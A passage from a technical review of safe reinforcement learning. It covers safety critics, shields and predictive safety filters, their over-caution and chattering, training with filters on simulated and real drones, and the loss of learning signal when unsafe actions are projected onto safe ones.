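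A second theorem covers the trade-off between safety and policy improvement. The gap between the best possible return and the return after $T$ updates has an extra term proportional to $K/T$, where

$$K \le (1-\chi) + \frac{4\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A stricter limit (a smaller $\chi$) makes $K$ larger, which may slow learning, but the extra term still shrinks as training goes on. At the same settings, tightening the limit from 10% to zero adds only 0.1 to $K$, whose second part is about 5,600.

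The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested five simulated tasks, including a car avoiding traps and a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower growth in reward. Their critic cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and its reward was similar to or better than that of every other method tested, including one with no safety constraint. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite a few times, mostly early on, when the critic was still inaccurate.

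These results show little sign of harmful over-caution. Performance was also nearly the same when $\alpha$, the weight on overestimation, was 0.05, 0.5 or 5. However, Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that a much larger $\alpha$ could make the critic reject every action. If the gate had no fallback, the agent would then stop moving. Later sections cover policies that combine this critic with extra information about danger, and a critic paired with a differentiable filter.

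### How an overestimate can sustain itself

The invented example of the short route and the detour showed that a gate can keep its own critic's mistake in place. A second invented case, a walking robot and a ramp, separates the steps:

1. The data contain few failures, and some of them are falls on the ramp from when the robot could hardly walk.
2. The critic learns from these falls that the ramp is dangerous. The robot now walks well, so the estimate is too high.
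3. The gate replaces every attempt to climb the ramp with another action.
4. The robot collects no new data on the ramp, so the critic has nothing to correct its estimate with.

The conservative loss could make this worse. If the policy keeps proposing the ramp and the gate keeps replacing it, the first term of the loss raises the risk estimate for the ramp and the second lowers it for the replacement. This need not continue, because the policy also receives a penalty for estimated risk and may stop proposing the ramp. Safe experience on gentler slopes may also lower the ramp's estimate, because a neural network generalises between similar situations.

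Researchers have measured some of these steps and inferred others. They have direct evidence that critics overestimate risk. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of several critics with a map of the true costs in a simulated driving task. The conservative critic predicted high costs across the whole arena, even far from any hazard. But it was built to overestimate, so this does not show that a shortage of failures causes overestimates. The third step needs no experiment, since a gate blocks whatever its critic rates above the threshold.

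Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) give a partial example of how vetoes affect the data in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. They first train a safety policy and its critics in simulation. A second policy then learns to reach goals, and the safety policy takes over whenever the critics predict too much risk. In describing their method, they write that the safety policy generates a large majority of the early data because the untrained goal policy acts almost at random, but they give no count. Many of these takeovers were probably justified. The critics also no longer change in the second phase, so the experiment cannot show whether the lack of data from overridden actions would have kept a risk estimate too high.

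The experiments measured how much the gate restricted the agent. In one task, a cart has to reach various positions on a track while balancing a pole. The gated agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent without a gate. With strict thresholds, the gated agent made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals. Part of this loss comes from keeping the cart safe, because some goals lie close to the ends of the track, where the cart fails. In a second task with a simulated drone, the gated agent reached almost as many goals as the ungated one and made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps.

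The fourth step, in which missing data keep the estimate wrong, is supported mainly by argument. Brorholt and colleagues' learned shield kept an aircraft on an early, mediocre route, which is a close parallel, but the shield counted transitions in a table instead of using a neural network. None of these studies follows a single wrong estimate through all four steps.

### Switching the gate on gradually

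He, León and Belardinelli (2021) note in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* that if an untrained network happens to label every state unsafe, the gate can stop the agent from exploring, and the network may then never learn which states are safe. To prevent this, they leave the gate off at first.

Latent shielding learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate what might follow an action. In a grid world that the agent sees as images, the shield simulates 20 short futures for each proposed action and blocks the action if too many of them contain a violation. The shield is off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode until the 20th, every second episode until the 30th, and every episode after that. The permitted share of unsafe futures also starts to fall during this period, from 50% towards 12.5% at the end of training.

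During the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule consistently earned more reward than agents whose gate was on from the start. This fits the argument about exploration, but the punishment signal may also explain it. The agent receives a punishment instead of its normal reward whenever the gate intervenes, so a poor early gate also teaches the policy to avoid harmless actions. He and colleagues compared only the reward of the two groups, so their results don't show how many extra violations the schedule caused.

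The full method reduced violations compared with an agent that had no gate. In a grid with a fixed layout, it cut violations during training from 2,306 to 1,262 and violations per test episode from 2.25 to 0.30, while raising test reward from 13,148 to 15,067. When the layout changed between episodes, the gate still prevented most violations in testing but only 8% of those in training. In a task where a car with occasionally sticking controls has to stop close to a cliff edge, neither agent went over the edge in testing, but the gated agent earned less reward (8.57 versus 10.76). The lower reward may reflect over-caution, although rewards varied a lot between test episodes.

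### Caution in proportion to uncertainty

Bethell and colleagues keep the veto active throughout and try to improve the critic. They argue that a conservative critic overestimates cost even where it has plenty of data, which makes it hard for the policy to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) is meant to overestimate mainly where its estimates are uncertain or costs are high.

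For each recorded action, USC calculates an uncertainty score $u$, which is high if the critic's parameters are very sensitive to that record and the rest of the training batch contains little like it. The score determines how much weight the conservative part of the loss receives:

$$\tilde{u} = \log(1+u) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the estimated cost is above the batch average} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

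The logarithm keeps a few extreme scores from dominating. Bethell and colleagues say the conservative part raises the estimated cost of randomly chosen alternative actions. Their printed formula has the opposite sign, so minimising it would lower those estimates. Their published code is probably a better guide to what they ran.

A second step, called refinement, deals with places where data are scarce. It takes the records with the most uncertain estimates, finds similar records with more certain ones, and moves the uncertain estimates towards a weighted average of the costs in those similar records. A limit on the size of each change keeps the critic stable. Refinement could break the self-sustaining loop without sending the agent anywhere dangerous, but it adds no new observations, and averaging will make a hazard between two safe places look safe.

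If the estimated cost of the proposed action is too high, USC adds random noise to the action to produce alternatives and executes the one with the lowest estimated cost. USC also penalizes the policy for estimated cost.

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks. In two, a car drives to a goal among hazards. In another two, it has to press the right button. In the last two, a robot arm and a running robot must stay within speed limits. They compared USC with two other critics, a standard one like SQRL's and a conservative one, and with three methods that constrain or penalise cost without a veto (PID-Lag, CPO and RCPO). They also compared it with DDPG, an ordinary reinforcement learning method with no safety mechanism. They ran each method five times.

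The differences are clearest in the button tasks. Reward and cost are averaged over training, and the cost limit is 5. Success is the share of ten test runs in which the trained agent pressed the right button.

| Method | Button 1: reward | Cost | Success | Button 2: reward | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG (no safety) | 6.20 | 9.50 | 90% | 7.51 | 10.30 | 100% |
| PID-Lag (penalty only) | 2.49 | 4.50 | 0% | 1.30 | 3.40 | 0% |
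| Standard critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 50% | 2.48 | 4.04 | 0% |
| Conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 70% | 6.45 | 6.49 | 80% |
| USC without refinement | 6.31 | 6.37 | 100% | 7.49 | 8.02 | 100% |
| USC | 6.38 | 6.02 | 100% | 7.69 | 6.32 | 100% |

The claim that USC reduces violations by up to 40% matches the comparison with DDPG in these two tasks, where USC's cost was 37% and 39% lower. Its costs were about the same as the conservative critic's, slightly higher in the first task and slightly lower in the second, but it earned higher reward and succeeded more reliably. USC and the conservative critic both exceeded the cost limit of 5 in each task.

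The standard-critic and PID-Lag agents were the most cautious. In the second button task, neither pressed the right button in testing, and both had a cost of zero. PID-Lag has no gate, so a penalty on cost can be enough to produce this behaviour. The agents with critics had both a penalty and a gate, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The standard critic also did worse here than the critic designed to overestimate.

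The other headline claim is that USC reduces error by about 83% compared with the standard critic. This is error in the slopes of the predicted costs, not in the estimates of cost or risk themselves. Slopes matter because the policy learns from how the predicted cost changes when its action changes. Bethell and colleagues mapped each critic's predicted costs in the harder driving task and compared the map's slopes with the true ones. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the standard critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for USC. The conservative critic's map best separated hazardous from safe areas, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for USC.

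In the only ablation, which removes the refinement step, USC earned more reward than the conservative critic in both button tasks but also had higher costs. Weighting caution by uncertainty therefore seems to have increased reward but reduced safety. Average cost was lower with refinement in all six tasks, but in the running task average reward was also lower, at 3.76 compared with 6.64. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation in the results, and refinement was not tested with an ordinary conservative critic. USC also took 20 hours per run to train in the harder driving task, compared with 10 for the other methods.

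The trained USC agents had average test costs of 15.90 and 13.60 in the button tasks, where the limit was 5, but the tests may have used a different cost scale from training. Each contact with a hazard had a cost of 0.2 in training, whereas the test costs all look like averages of whole numbers. If each contact had a cost of 1 in the tests, the averages would be about 3.2 and 2.7 on the training scale, within the limit.

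### Lowering the value of risky actions

All the gates so far make a yes-or-no decision about each action. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, add a gradual adjustment. Their method is for agents that cannot observe everything that matters, such as a controller that gives insulin without knowing what the patient has just eaten. From a short history of observations and actions, it predicts the risk $\hat\rho$ that each possible action will soon cause a violation. Several critics also estimate the return of each action, and the method combines the highest estimate $Q^+$ with the lowest, $Q^-$:

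$$Q^{\text{gate}} = (1-\hat\rho)\,Q^{+} + \hat\rho\,Q^{-}$$

Suppose the critics' estimates for an action range from 4 to 10. Its adjusted value is 9.4 at a risk of 0.1 and 8.8 at a risk of 0.2. The adjustment has no effect when the critics agree, because the highest and lowest estimates are equal. A separate penalty on predicted risk during training covers that case. In the glucose experiments, the gate blocks actions with a risk above 0.25. If all actions exceed that limit, the agent takes the least risky one.

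A moderate overestimate of risk does less harm under this scheme. If the estimate stays below the threshold, the action loses some value, but the agent can still try it and collect the data that would correct the estimate. An estimate above the threshold blocks the action, as it would with an ordinary gate. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their method corrects wrong estimates faster.

In a simulated navigation task, the method had a cost of 36.93, compared with 109.87 for PPO, but its reward was also lower, at 5.39 compared with 11.37. Two constrained methods had even lower costs, 25.67 and 5.67, but their average reward was below zero. In the glucose task, adult patients spent 82.0% of the time in the healthy range, compared with 77.3% under PPO. They also spent more time with dangerously low blood sugar, 4.2% compared with 2.2%, and raising the risk threshold increased that time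 further.

The predicted risk was on the same side of the threshold as the risk calculated afterwards in 98% of steps. It was above the threshold in 47.6% of steps. If these figures are for the doses the controller gave, as the comparison with real outcomes suggests, then no dose passed the check in nearly half of all steps, and the controller gave the least risky one.

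## A predictive safety filter on a quadrotor drone

A learned critic needs examples of failure before it can predict failure. A drone's safety filter can check actions before the drone has crashed, because engineers can write approximate equations of motion in advance. One such filter is adapted from model predictive control, a method that uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the system's new state.

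### A plan that ends somewhere safe

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a predictive safety filter that can work with any reinforcement learning method. At each step, it takes the action $u_L$ that the policy proposes and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathbb{X},\;\; u_i \in \mathbb{U},\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}$$

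Here $x_0$ is the current state, $f$ is the model, $\mathbb{X}$ contains the allowed states and $\mathbb{U}$ the allowed actions. The plan has $N$ steps and must end in $\mathcal{S}$, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. For a drone, $\mathcal{S}$ could be the states close to a steady hover.

The filter executes only $u_0$, the first action of the plan, and keeps the rest as a backup. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action, $u_0$ is that action. Otherwise, $u_0$ is the closest action that can begin a safe plan.

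Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs half a metre to stop. A filter that checked only the next 0.02-second step would let the drone come within 4 cm of the wall before intervening, which is too late to stop it. A predictive filter starts braking about half a metre from the wall, because no plan that brakes later can stop the drone in time.

The same example shows how a predictive filter can be too cautious. Stopping from 2 m/s takes 0.5 seconds. If the plan covers only 0.4 seconds and must end with the drone stopped, the filter limits it to 1.6 m/s, even in open space. A longer plan removes this restriction but takes more computing time.

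If the filter finds a safe plan at the start, it can find one at every later step. After the first action, the remaining $N-1$ actions still lead to the safe region, and the known controller can supply one more action there. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) proves this for a model with errors up to a known size. Its filter tracks every state the system might be in and requires all of them to stay within the limits, so a less accurate model makes the filter more cautious.

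### Chattering

A policy trained without the filter may keep steering the drone towards a forbidden area. The filter lets the drone approach the boundary and then pushes it back. Once the drone has moved away, the policy's actions are safe again, so the filter stops intervening and the drone returns to the boundary. Control engineers call this oscillation chattering.

Chattering, the rapid reversal of the controls, makes flight inefficient and can also make it unsafe. The safety guarantee assumes that the model's errors stay within a limit, which engineers estimate from test flights. Chattering may cause larger errors than those flights did.

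Chattering happens partly because the filter minimises only the current correction. A small correction now might avoid a large one later, but the formula above gives no credit for that. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore minimise the corrections over the next $M$ steps:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w(j)\,\|\pi(x_j) - u_j\|^2$$

The filter predicts the policy's future proposals $\pi(x_j)$ by running the policy on the model. The weights $w(j)$ fall by 15% per step, so earlier corrections count more.

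The filter was tested on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with four rotors, using a conventional controller that broke the position and speed limits. When the filter looked ten steps ahead instead of one, oscillation near the boundary fell from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter changed 194 of 497 actions instead of 76, but the overall size of its corrections fell by 31%. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much a filter restricts a policy. In simulation, looking ten steps ahead increased the solution time per problem by about 60%, compared with 7% for two steps.

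### Training the policy with its filter

The policy can also learn to work with the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested three changes to training, separately and together.

The first is to filter the agent's actions during training. The agent learned with PPO, an on-policy method, so its proposed action was recorded with the outcome of the action that was actually executed. In effect, the filter becomes part of the environment in which the agent learns.

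The second is to penalise corrections. If $r$ is the ordinary reward, the agent receives

$$r^{\alpha} = r - \alpha\,\|u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}}\|^2$$

The weight $\alpha$ scales the penalty for a correction, which grows with the size of the correction, unlike the fixed penalty of 100 in the Snake experiments. The filter can turn different proposals into the same action, a problem that the next section explains, and the penalty lets the agent learn to favor one of them over another.

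The third change is to start every episode in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. A drone can be inside all its limits and still be moving too fast to stay there. The program draws a random starting state, runs the filter, and draws again if the filter finds no safe plan.

The task was to fly a simulated Crazyflie around a figure eight in 5 seconds. The controller acted 50 times per second and earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to a moving target, so the maximum return was 250. The task also limited position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure eight, so the drone could not follow the whole path without violating them.

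Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each version with five different random seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting states. They compared agents that had all three changes with agents that had none. Some of the unfiltered agents instead received a fixed penalty $\beta$ on every step that broke a limit.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Rate of change of controls, filter on | Training steps with a violation |
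|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

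The clearest benefit was safety during training, when violations fell from 82.8% of steps to 0.22%. Tilting or turning too fast counts as a violation, so the first figure does not mean that the drone crashed most of the time. The few remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty, so that its optimisation problem always had a solution. No version violated the limits in testing with the filter on.

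The gain in final return was much smaller. With the filter on in testing, filtered training with $\alpha = 1$ reached a return of 214.1, about 7% more than training with neither filter nor penalty, but less than 2% more than the 210.3 reached with the best plain penalty. The standard deviations were about 14 points, although part of that spread comes from the different starting states.

Even this small advantage may not come from the filter. The filtered agents also trained from safe starting states, and the test used starting states chosen the same way. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the three changes separately, safe starts improved both learning speed and final return. They did not compare the filtered agents with agents that had safe starts and a plain violation penalty.

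Both kinds of penalty can make a policy over-conservative. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 smoothed the controls but reduced the return by 11.7 points, and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced it by 11.2. With $\beta$ above 1, training did not converge. The filter was the same in every test, so these reductions came from what the policies had learned.

### What happens when the filter is removed

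The policies trained without a filter got higher returns when flown without one than with one. In Snake, however, adding a shield to an agent trained without one raised its score. A collision in Snake loses the game, but the drone's return depends only on how closely it follows its target, so a drone that ignores the limits can still get a high return.

For the policies trained with a filter, the effect of removing it depended on $\alpha$. Return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and from 214.1 to 31.2 with $\alpha = 1$, but hardly changed with $\alpha = 10$ or 100.

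If the squared size of a correction is 0.05, the penalty at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.005 points, which is negligible next to a reward of up to 1 per step. The policy can then output almost any command and rely on the filter to turn it into reasonable flight. At $\alpha = 10$, the penalty for the same correction is 0.5 points, half the highest reward for a step, so the policy itself has to learn the limits and output commands that already respect them.

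The transfer was incomplete. Without the filter, larger penalties led to fewer violations, but every policy still broke limits. At $\alpha = 10$, the standard deviation of the return was 14 with the filter and 50 without it, so some unfiltered flights must have gone much worse than the average. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even when training penalises corrections.

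In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) ran a navigation experiment that separates the effect of the filter from that of the penalty. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Their filter uses a control barrier function, here the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, to lower the robot's maximum approach speed as it gets closer. The robot received a penalty when it proposed an action that would exceed this limit. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

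| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no protection. Adding the penalty during training prevented most of this loss. However, for a robot that would later run without a filter, training with the penalty alone worked almost as well as training with both. The benefit of including the filter was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement. Without a filter, policies trained with both then succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for those trained with only the penalty. The filter also prevented collisions during training.

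A real humanoid robot trained with the combined method avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter, though with no guarantee of safety. Noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on such a robot.

Other drone experiments differ on how much safe behavior a policy retains once its safety layer is removed. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling. Removing the safety layer after training reduced the share of safe flights from 100% to zero. Adding the layer only after training kept every flight safe but made tracking 41% to 45% worse. The target loop goes above the ceiling, so a policy that depends on the layer has a strong incentive to fly too high.

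In *CALOS* (2026), by contrast, quadrotor policies trained with a safety layer still flew accurately when the layer was off. Their average sideways error was 55% to 74% lower than that of policies trained with ordinary PPO. This error does not measure how often the drones would have broken a limit.

### Flights with a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew them on a real Crazyflie. The drone had to fly a horizontal figure eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum possible return was 375. They flew each version five times with the filter on.

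| Training | Return on the real drone | Rate of change of controls | Simulated training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Filtered training with $\alpha = 1$ scored 20% higher than training with neither filter nor penalty. Training with the plain penalty scored only 4.4 points (1.4%) lower than filtered training and produced smoother flight. If all five flights used the same trained policy, a second training run could easily change the order.

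The filter was less effective during training here than in the first simulation. With $\alpha = 1$, 6.3% of training steps still broke a limit. The limits were again soft, and the simulator added random noise and varied the drone's dynamics.

For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also set the filter's limit on model error at 0.0515, the average measured error plus three standard deviations, although the largest error they measured was 0.1267. They chose the lower limit because there were many outliers. A limit of 0.1267 would have made the filter more cautious. With the lower limit, the proof does not cover every error they measured.

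### The cost in computing time

In the first simulation, a training step took 2.3 milliseconds without the filter and 11.6 with it at $\alpha = 1$, about five times as long. Agents trained with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training needed, which took about half the computing time. They passed a return of 200 in 40% of the steps, but this took about twice as much computing time as standard training.

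In the more detailed simulator, each step was already slow, so the filter increased the time per step by only 14%, from 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds. On a real robot, where each step takes a fixed amount of time and a crash can end the experiment, the number of steps matters more than the computing time.

Training with a filter may help most when data are scarce. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated drone to fly through mazes by imitating an expert controller. With 10,000 examples, policies trained with the filter reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights, compared with 60 for policies given the filter only after training. With 20,000 examples, the policies trained with the filter did worse, reaching the goal 90 times compared with 102. They also did worse with the full set of about 83,000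 examples, at 96 compared with 102. No drone hit a wall while the filter was on. Imitation involves no trial and error, so more data may have a different effect in reinforcement learning.

### A guide robot that needed some unsafe actions

An earlier experiment shows that blocking every unsafe action during training can go badly wrong. In *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot to lead a person by a rigid harness. For each possible step, their shield predicts the area the robot and the person will pass through and checks it for obstacles with a laser scanner. The shield predicts only one step ahead and has no backup plan.

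The shield multiplies the probability of each unsafe action by a suppression factor. A factor of 0 blocks the action completely, and a factor of 1 leaves its probability unchanged. Kim and colleagues varied the factor during training, then tested with full blocking. They also tested a policy that never had a shield.

| Factor in training | Factor in testing | Collision-free episodes, perfect sensors | Collision-free episodes, noisy sensors |
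|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full blocking) | 0 | training diverged | training diverged |
| 0.1 | 0 | 96% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 88% | 64% |
| 1 (no shield) | 0 | 92% | 72% |
| 1 (no shield) | 1 (no shield) | 32% | 52% |

Full blocking made training diverge with both kinds of sensor. Kim and colleagues think the robot probably explored too little, but they did not test this. But the drone and Snake agents both learned with full blocking. The drone's filter replaced an unsafe action with a similar safe one, which may have left its agent more freedom than the robot had after blocking removed some of its few available steps. Setting probabilities to exactly zero can also cause numerical problems in methods like PPO unless the software handles it carefully.

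With noisy sensors, moderate suppression gave the best result, 84% compared with 72% for a policy trained without a shield. The published averages are consistent with 50 test episodes per setting. If so, the difference is six episodes and could be chance. Using a shield in testing had a much clearer benefit with perfect sensors, where it raised the share of collision-free episodes from 32% to 92% for policies trained without one.

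For the real robot, Kim and colleagues used a factor of 0.5 in training and full blocking afterwards. The robot led a sighted person wearing an eye mask along three indoor routes of 121 to 146 metres without a collision.

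## Projecting unsafe actions onto safe ones, and the learning signal this loses

The drone's filter could turn very different commands into the same flight. This can happen with any gate that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Most policies for continuous actions learn from how the return changes when the action changes slightly, but slightly changing an unsafe action often has no effect on the return.

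### Two ways to train with the same filter

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of training a policy with this kind of gate. If the policy proposes action $u$ in state $x$, and $\mathbb{U}^{\varphi}_x$ is the set of safe actions there, the gate executes

$$\Phi(x,u) = \arg\min_{\tilde u \,\in\, \mathbb{U}^{\varphi}_x} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\tilde u - u\|^2$$

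Closest-point projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe set is convex, which ensures that only one safe action is nearest. In a convex set, every action on the straight line between two safe actions is also safe. This assumption can make a filter over-cautious. For example, if a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right but can't drive straight at it, the safe set has a gap in the middle. A designer who needs a convex set has to exclude one of the two sides.

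One way to train is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The critic learns the return that follows each proposal, $q(x,u)$, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained their drone this way. The other way is to make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then learns values only for executed actions $u^{\varphi}$, and training passes gradients back through the projection. (A gradient is a set of slopes that indicates how to change the network's weights to raise the return.) For a policy that always proposes the same action in the same state, the two gradients are

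$$\text{filter in environment:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi(x)\;\nabla_u q(x,u)\right]$$

$$\text{filter in policy:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi(x)\;\nabla_u \Phi(x,u)\;\nabla_{u^{\varphi}} q(x,u^{\varphi})\right]$$

The extra factor $\nabla_u \Phi$ measures how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) derived this factor and showed that policy gradients are biased without such a correction.

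Gros and colleagues also showed why learning the best action first and projecting it afterwards can be a mistake. Suppose an action has two parts and its value is $-(a_1-2)^2-(a_2-a_1)^2$, which is highest at (2, 2). If $a_1$ may not exceed 1, the closest safe action is (1, 2), with a value of −2. But (1, 1) is also safe and has a value of −1. The closest safe action is therefore not always the best one, so they recommend searching for the highest value within the safe set.

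### When different proposals become the same action

Suppose an action is a single number, actions from −1 to 1 are safe, and the reward is highest at 0.5. The filter executes 1 whether the policy proposes 1.5 or 3, so both proposals earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Lowering the proposal from 3 to 2.9 doesn't change the reward, so the policy gets no signal to go lower, even though 0.5 would earn more.

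If the filter is part of the policy, the derivative of the projection is 1 for proposals inside the safe range and 0 for those outside it. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by this derivative, so proposals outside the range produce no gradient. If the filter is part of the environment, the gradient vanishes in the critic instead. When the safe limit is 1, the filter turns proposals of 1, 1.5 and 3 into the same action. A perfect critic therefore gives them the same value, and its slope beyond 1 is zero.

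Researchers working on robots with physical limits on their actions already knew about the zero derivative. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, point out that the problem can be especially severe early in training, when an untrained policy's proposed actions are likely to be far outside the safe set.

A penalty on corrections restores the missing slope. If the agent loses $(u-1)^2$ whenever it proposes more than 1, the slope of the penalty is $2(u-1)$, which is 1 at a proposal of 1.5 and 4 at a proposal of 3. Training now lowers both proposals, and the larger one falls faster. Once a proposal is inside the safe range, the ordinary reward moves it to 0.5.

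A fixed penalty for every correction would not have this effect, because proposals of 1.5 and 3 would lose the same amount and the slope between them would still be zero. This may be another reason why the agents in the Snake experiments learned so little from the fixed penalty of 100. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often worked better than constant ones.

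In principle, the penalty need not reduce return. A policy that proposes 1 instead of 3 executes the same action and incurs no penalty. But policies usually explore by adding random noise to their actions, so a policy whose mean action is exactly 1 will overshoot about half the time. Lowering the mean reduces the penalty, but if 1 is the best action, it also loses some reward, and the loss grows with the weight of the penalty.

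Aliasing does not always matter, either. If the reward is highest at 2 instead of 0.5, the best safe action is 1, and the filter executes it for any proposal of 1 or more. A policy that already proposes such an action has nothing more to learn in that state while the filter stays on.

### Two dimensions

With more than one dimension, only part of the signal disappears. Suppose an action consists of a speed and a steering angle, and the speed may not exceed 1. The filter turns a proposal of (3, 0.2) into (1, 0.2). The derivative of the projection is now a matrix:

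$$\nabla_u \Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The policy can still learn to steer better, but it gets no signal about its speed. If the boundary is a sloping line, the filter removes the component of the gradient perpendicular to that line and keeps the component along it.

At a corner of the safe set, both components of the learning signal can disappear. If the steering angle may not exceed 1 either, the filter turns (3, 2) into (1, 1), and small changes to the 3 or the 2 don't change the result. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a navigation task. With the filter in the policy, the action moved to a corner of the safe set and stayed there.

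A curved boundary also weakens the remaining signal. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal is 3 away from its centre, a small sideways change in the proposal moves the executed action only a third as far.

### What the two formulations have in common

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. In both cases, the policy proposes an action, the projection turns it into a safe one, and that action is executed. The formulations differ only in whether the designer treats the projection as part of the environment or part of the agent. Any policy that uses only safe actions is available in both, since the filter leaves its proposals unchanged. The theorem compares two ways of training with the same filter, so it doesn't establish whether the filter itself lowers the best return. The next section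 addresses that question.

For some algorithms, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), the training is identical too. A2C samples proposed actions from a learned distribution, and its critic values only states. After each action, A2C compares the rewards that followed with the critic's estimate and makes the proposed action more likely if the rewards were higher. None of these quantities depends on where the filter is, and no gradient passes through the projection. Two A2C agents that start with the same weights and random numbers therefore stay identical throughout training. The proof does not cover PPO or SAC, which add further modifications.

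The two formulations differ for algorithms such as TD3, an improved version of DDPG, which train the policy by following the gradient of a critic that estimates the value of actions. The perpendicular part of this gradient is always zero when the filter is in the policy, but when the filter is in the environment, it is zero only if the critic is perfect. A neural network fits a smooth curve to limited data, so if a critic has learned that 0.5 is better than 1, its estimates may keep falling beyond 1. This slope is an error, but it pushes the proposal in the right direction. Other errors could push it the wrong way, but some signal is often better than none, so Markgraf and colleagues expect aliasing to do more harm when the filter is in the policy.

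### Three remedies

If the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is the same penalty as on the drone, a weight times the squared size of the correction. The critic's estimates then also reflect corrections later in the episode.

This does not work if the filter is in the policy, because the critic's gradient still has to pass through the projection, whose derivative is zero. Earlier researchers instead added the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions directly to the policy's training loss. The proposal appears directly in this term, so the term's gradient does not depend on the projection. But the distance loss considers only the current step. Its slope also shrinks to zero at the boundary, so it can bring a proposal of 3 down to about 1 but not to 0.5.

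Markgraf and colleagues propose a third option, a penalty critic. This second network predicts the total of all future corrections after a proposed action, and the policy learns to lower that total while raising the return. In their illustration, the distance loss moved the action to the boundary of the safe set, whereas the penalty critic moved it inside.

### Results in four tasks

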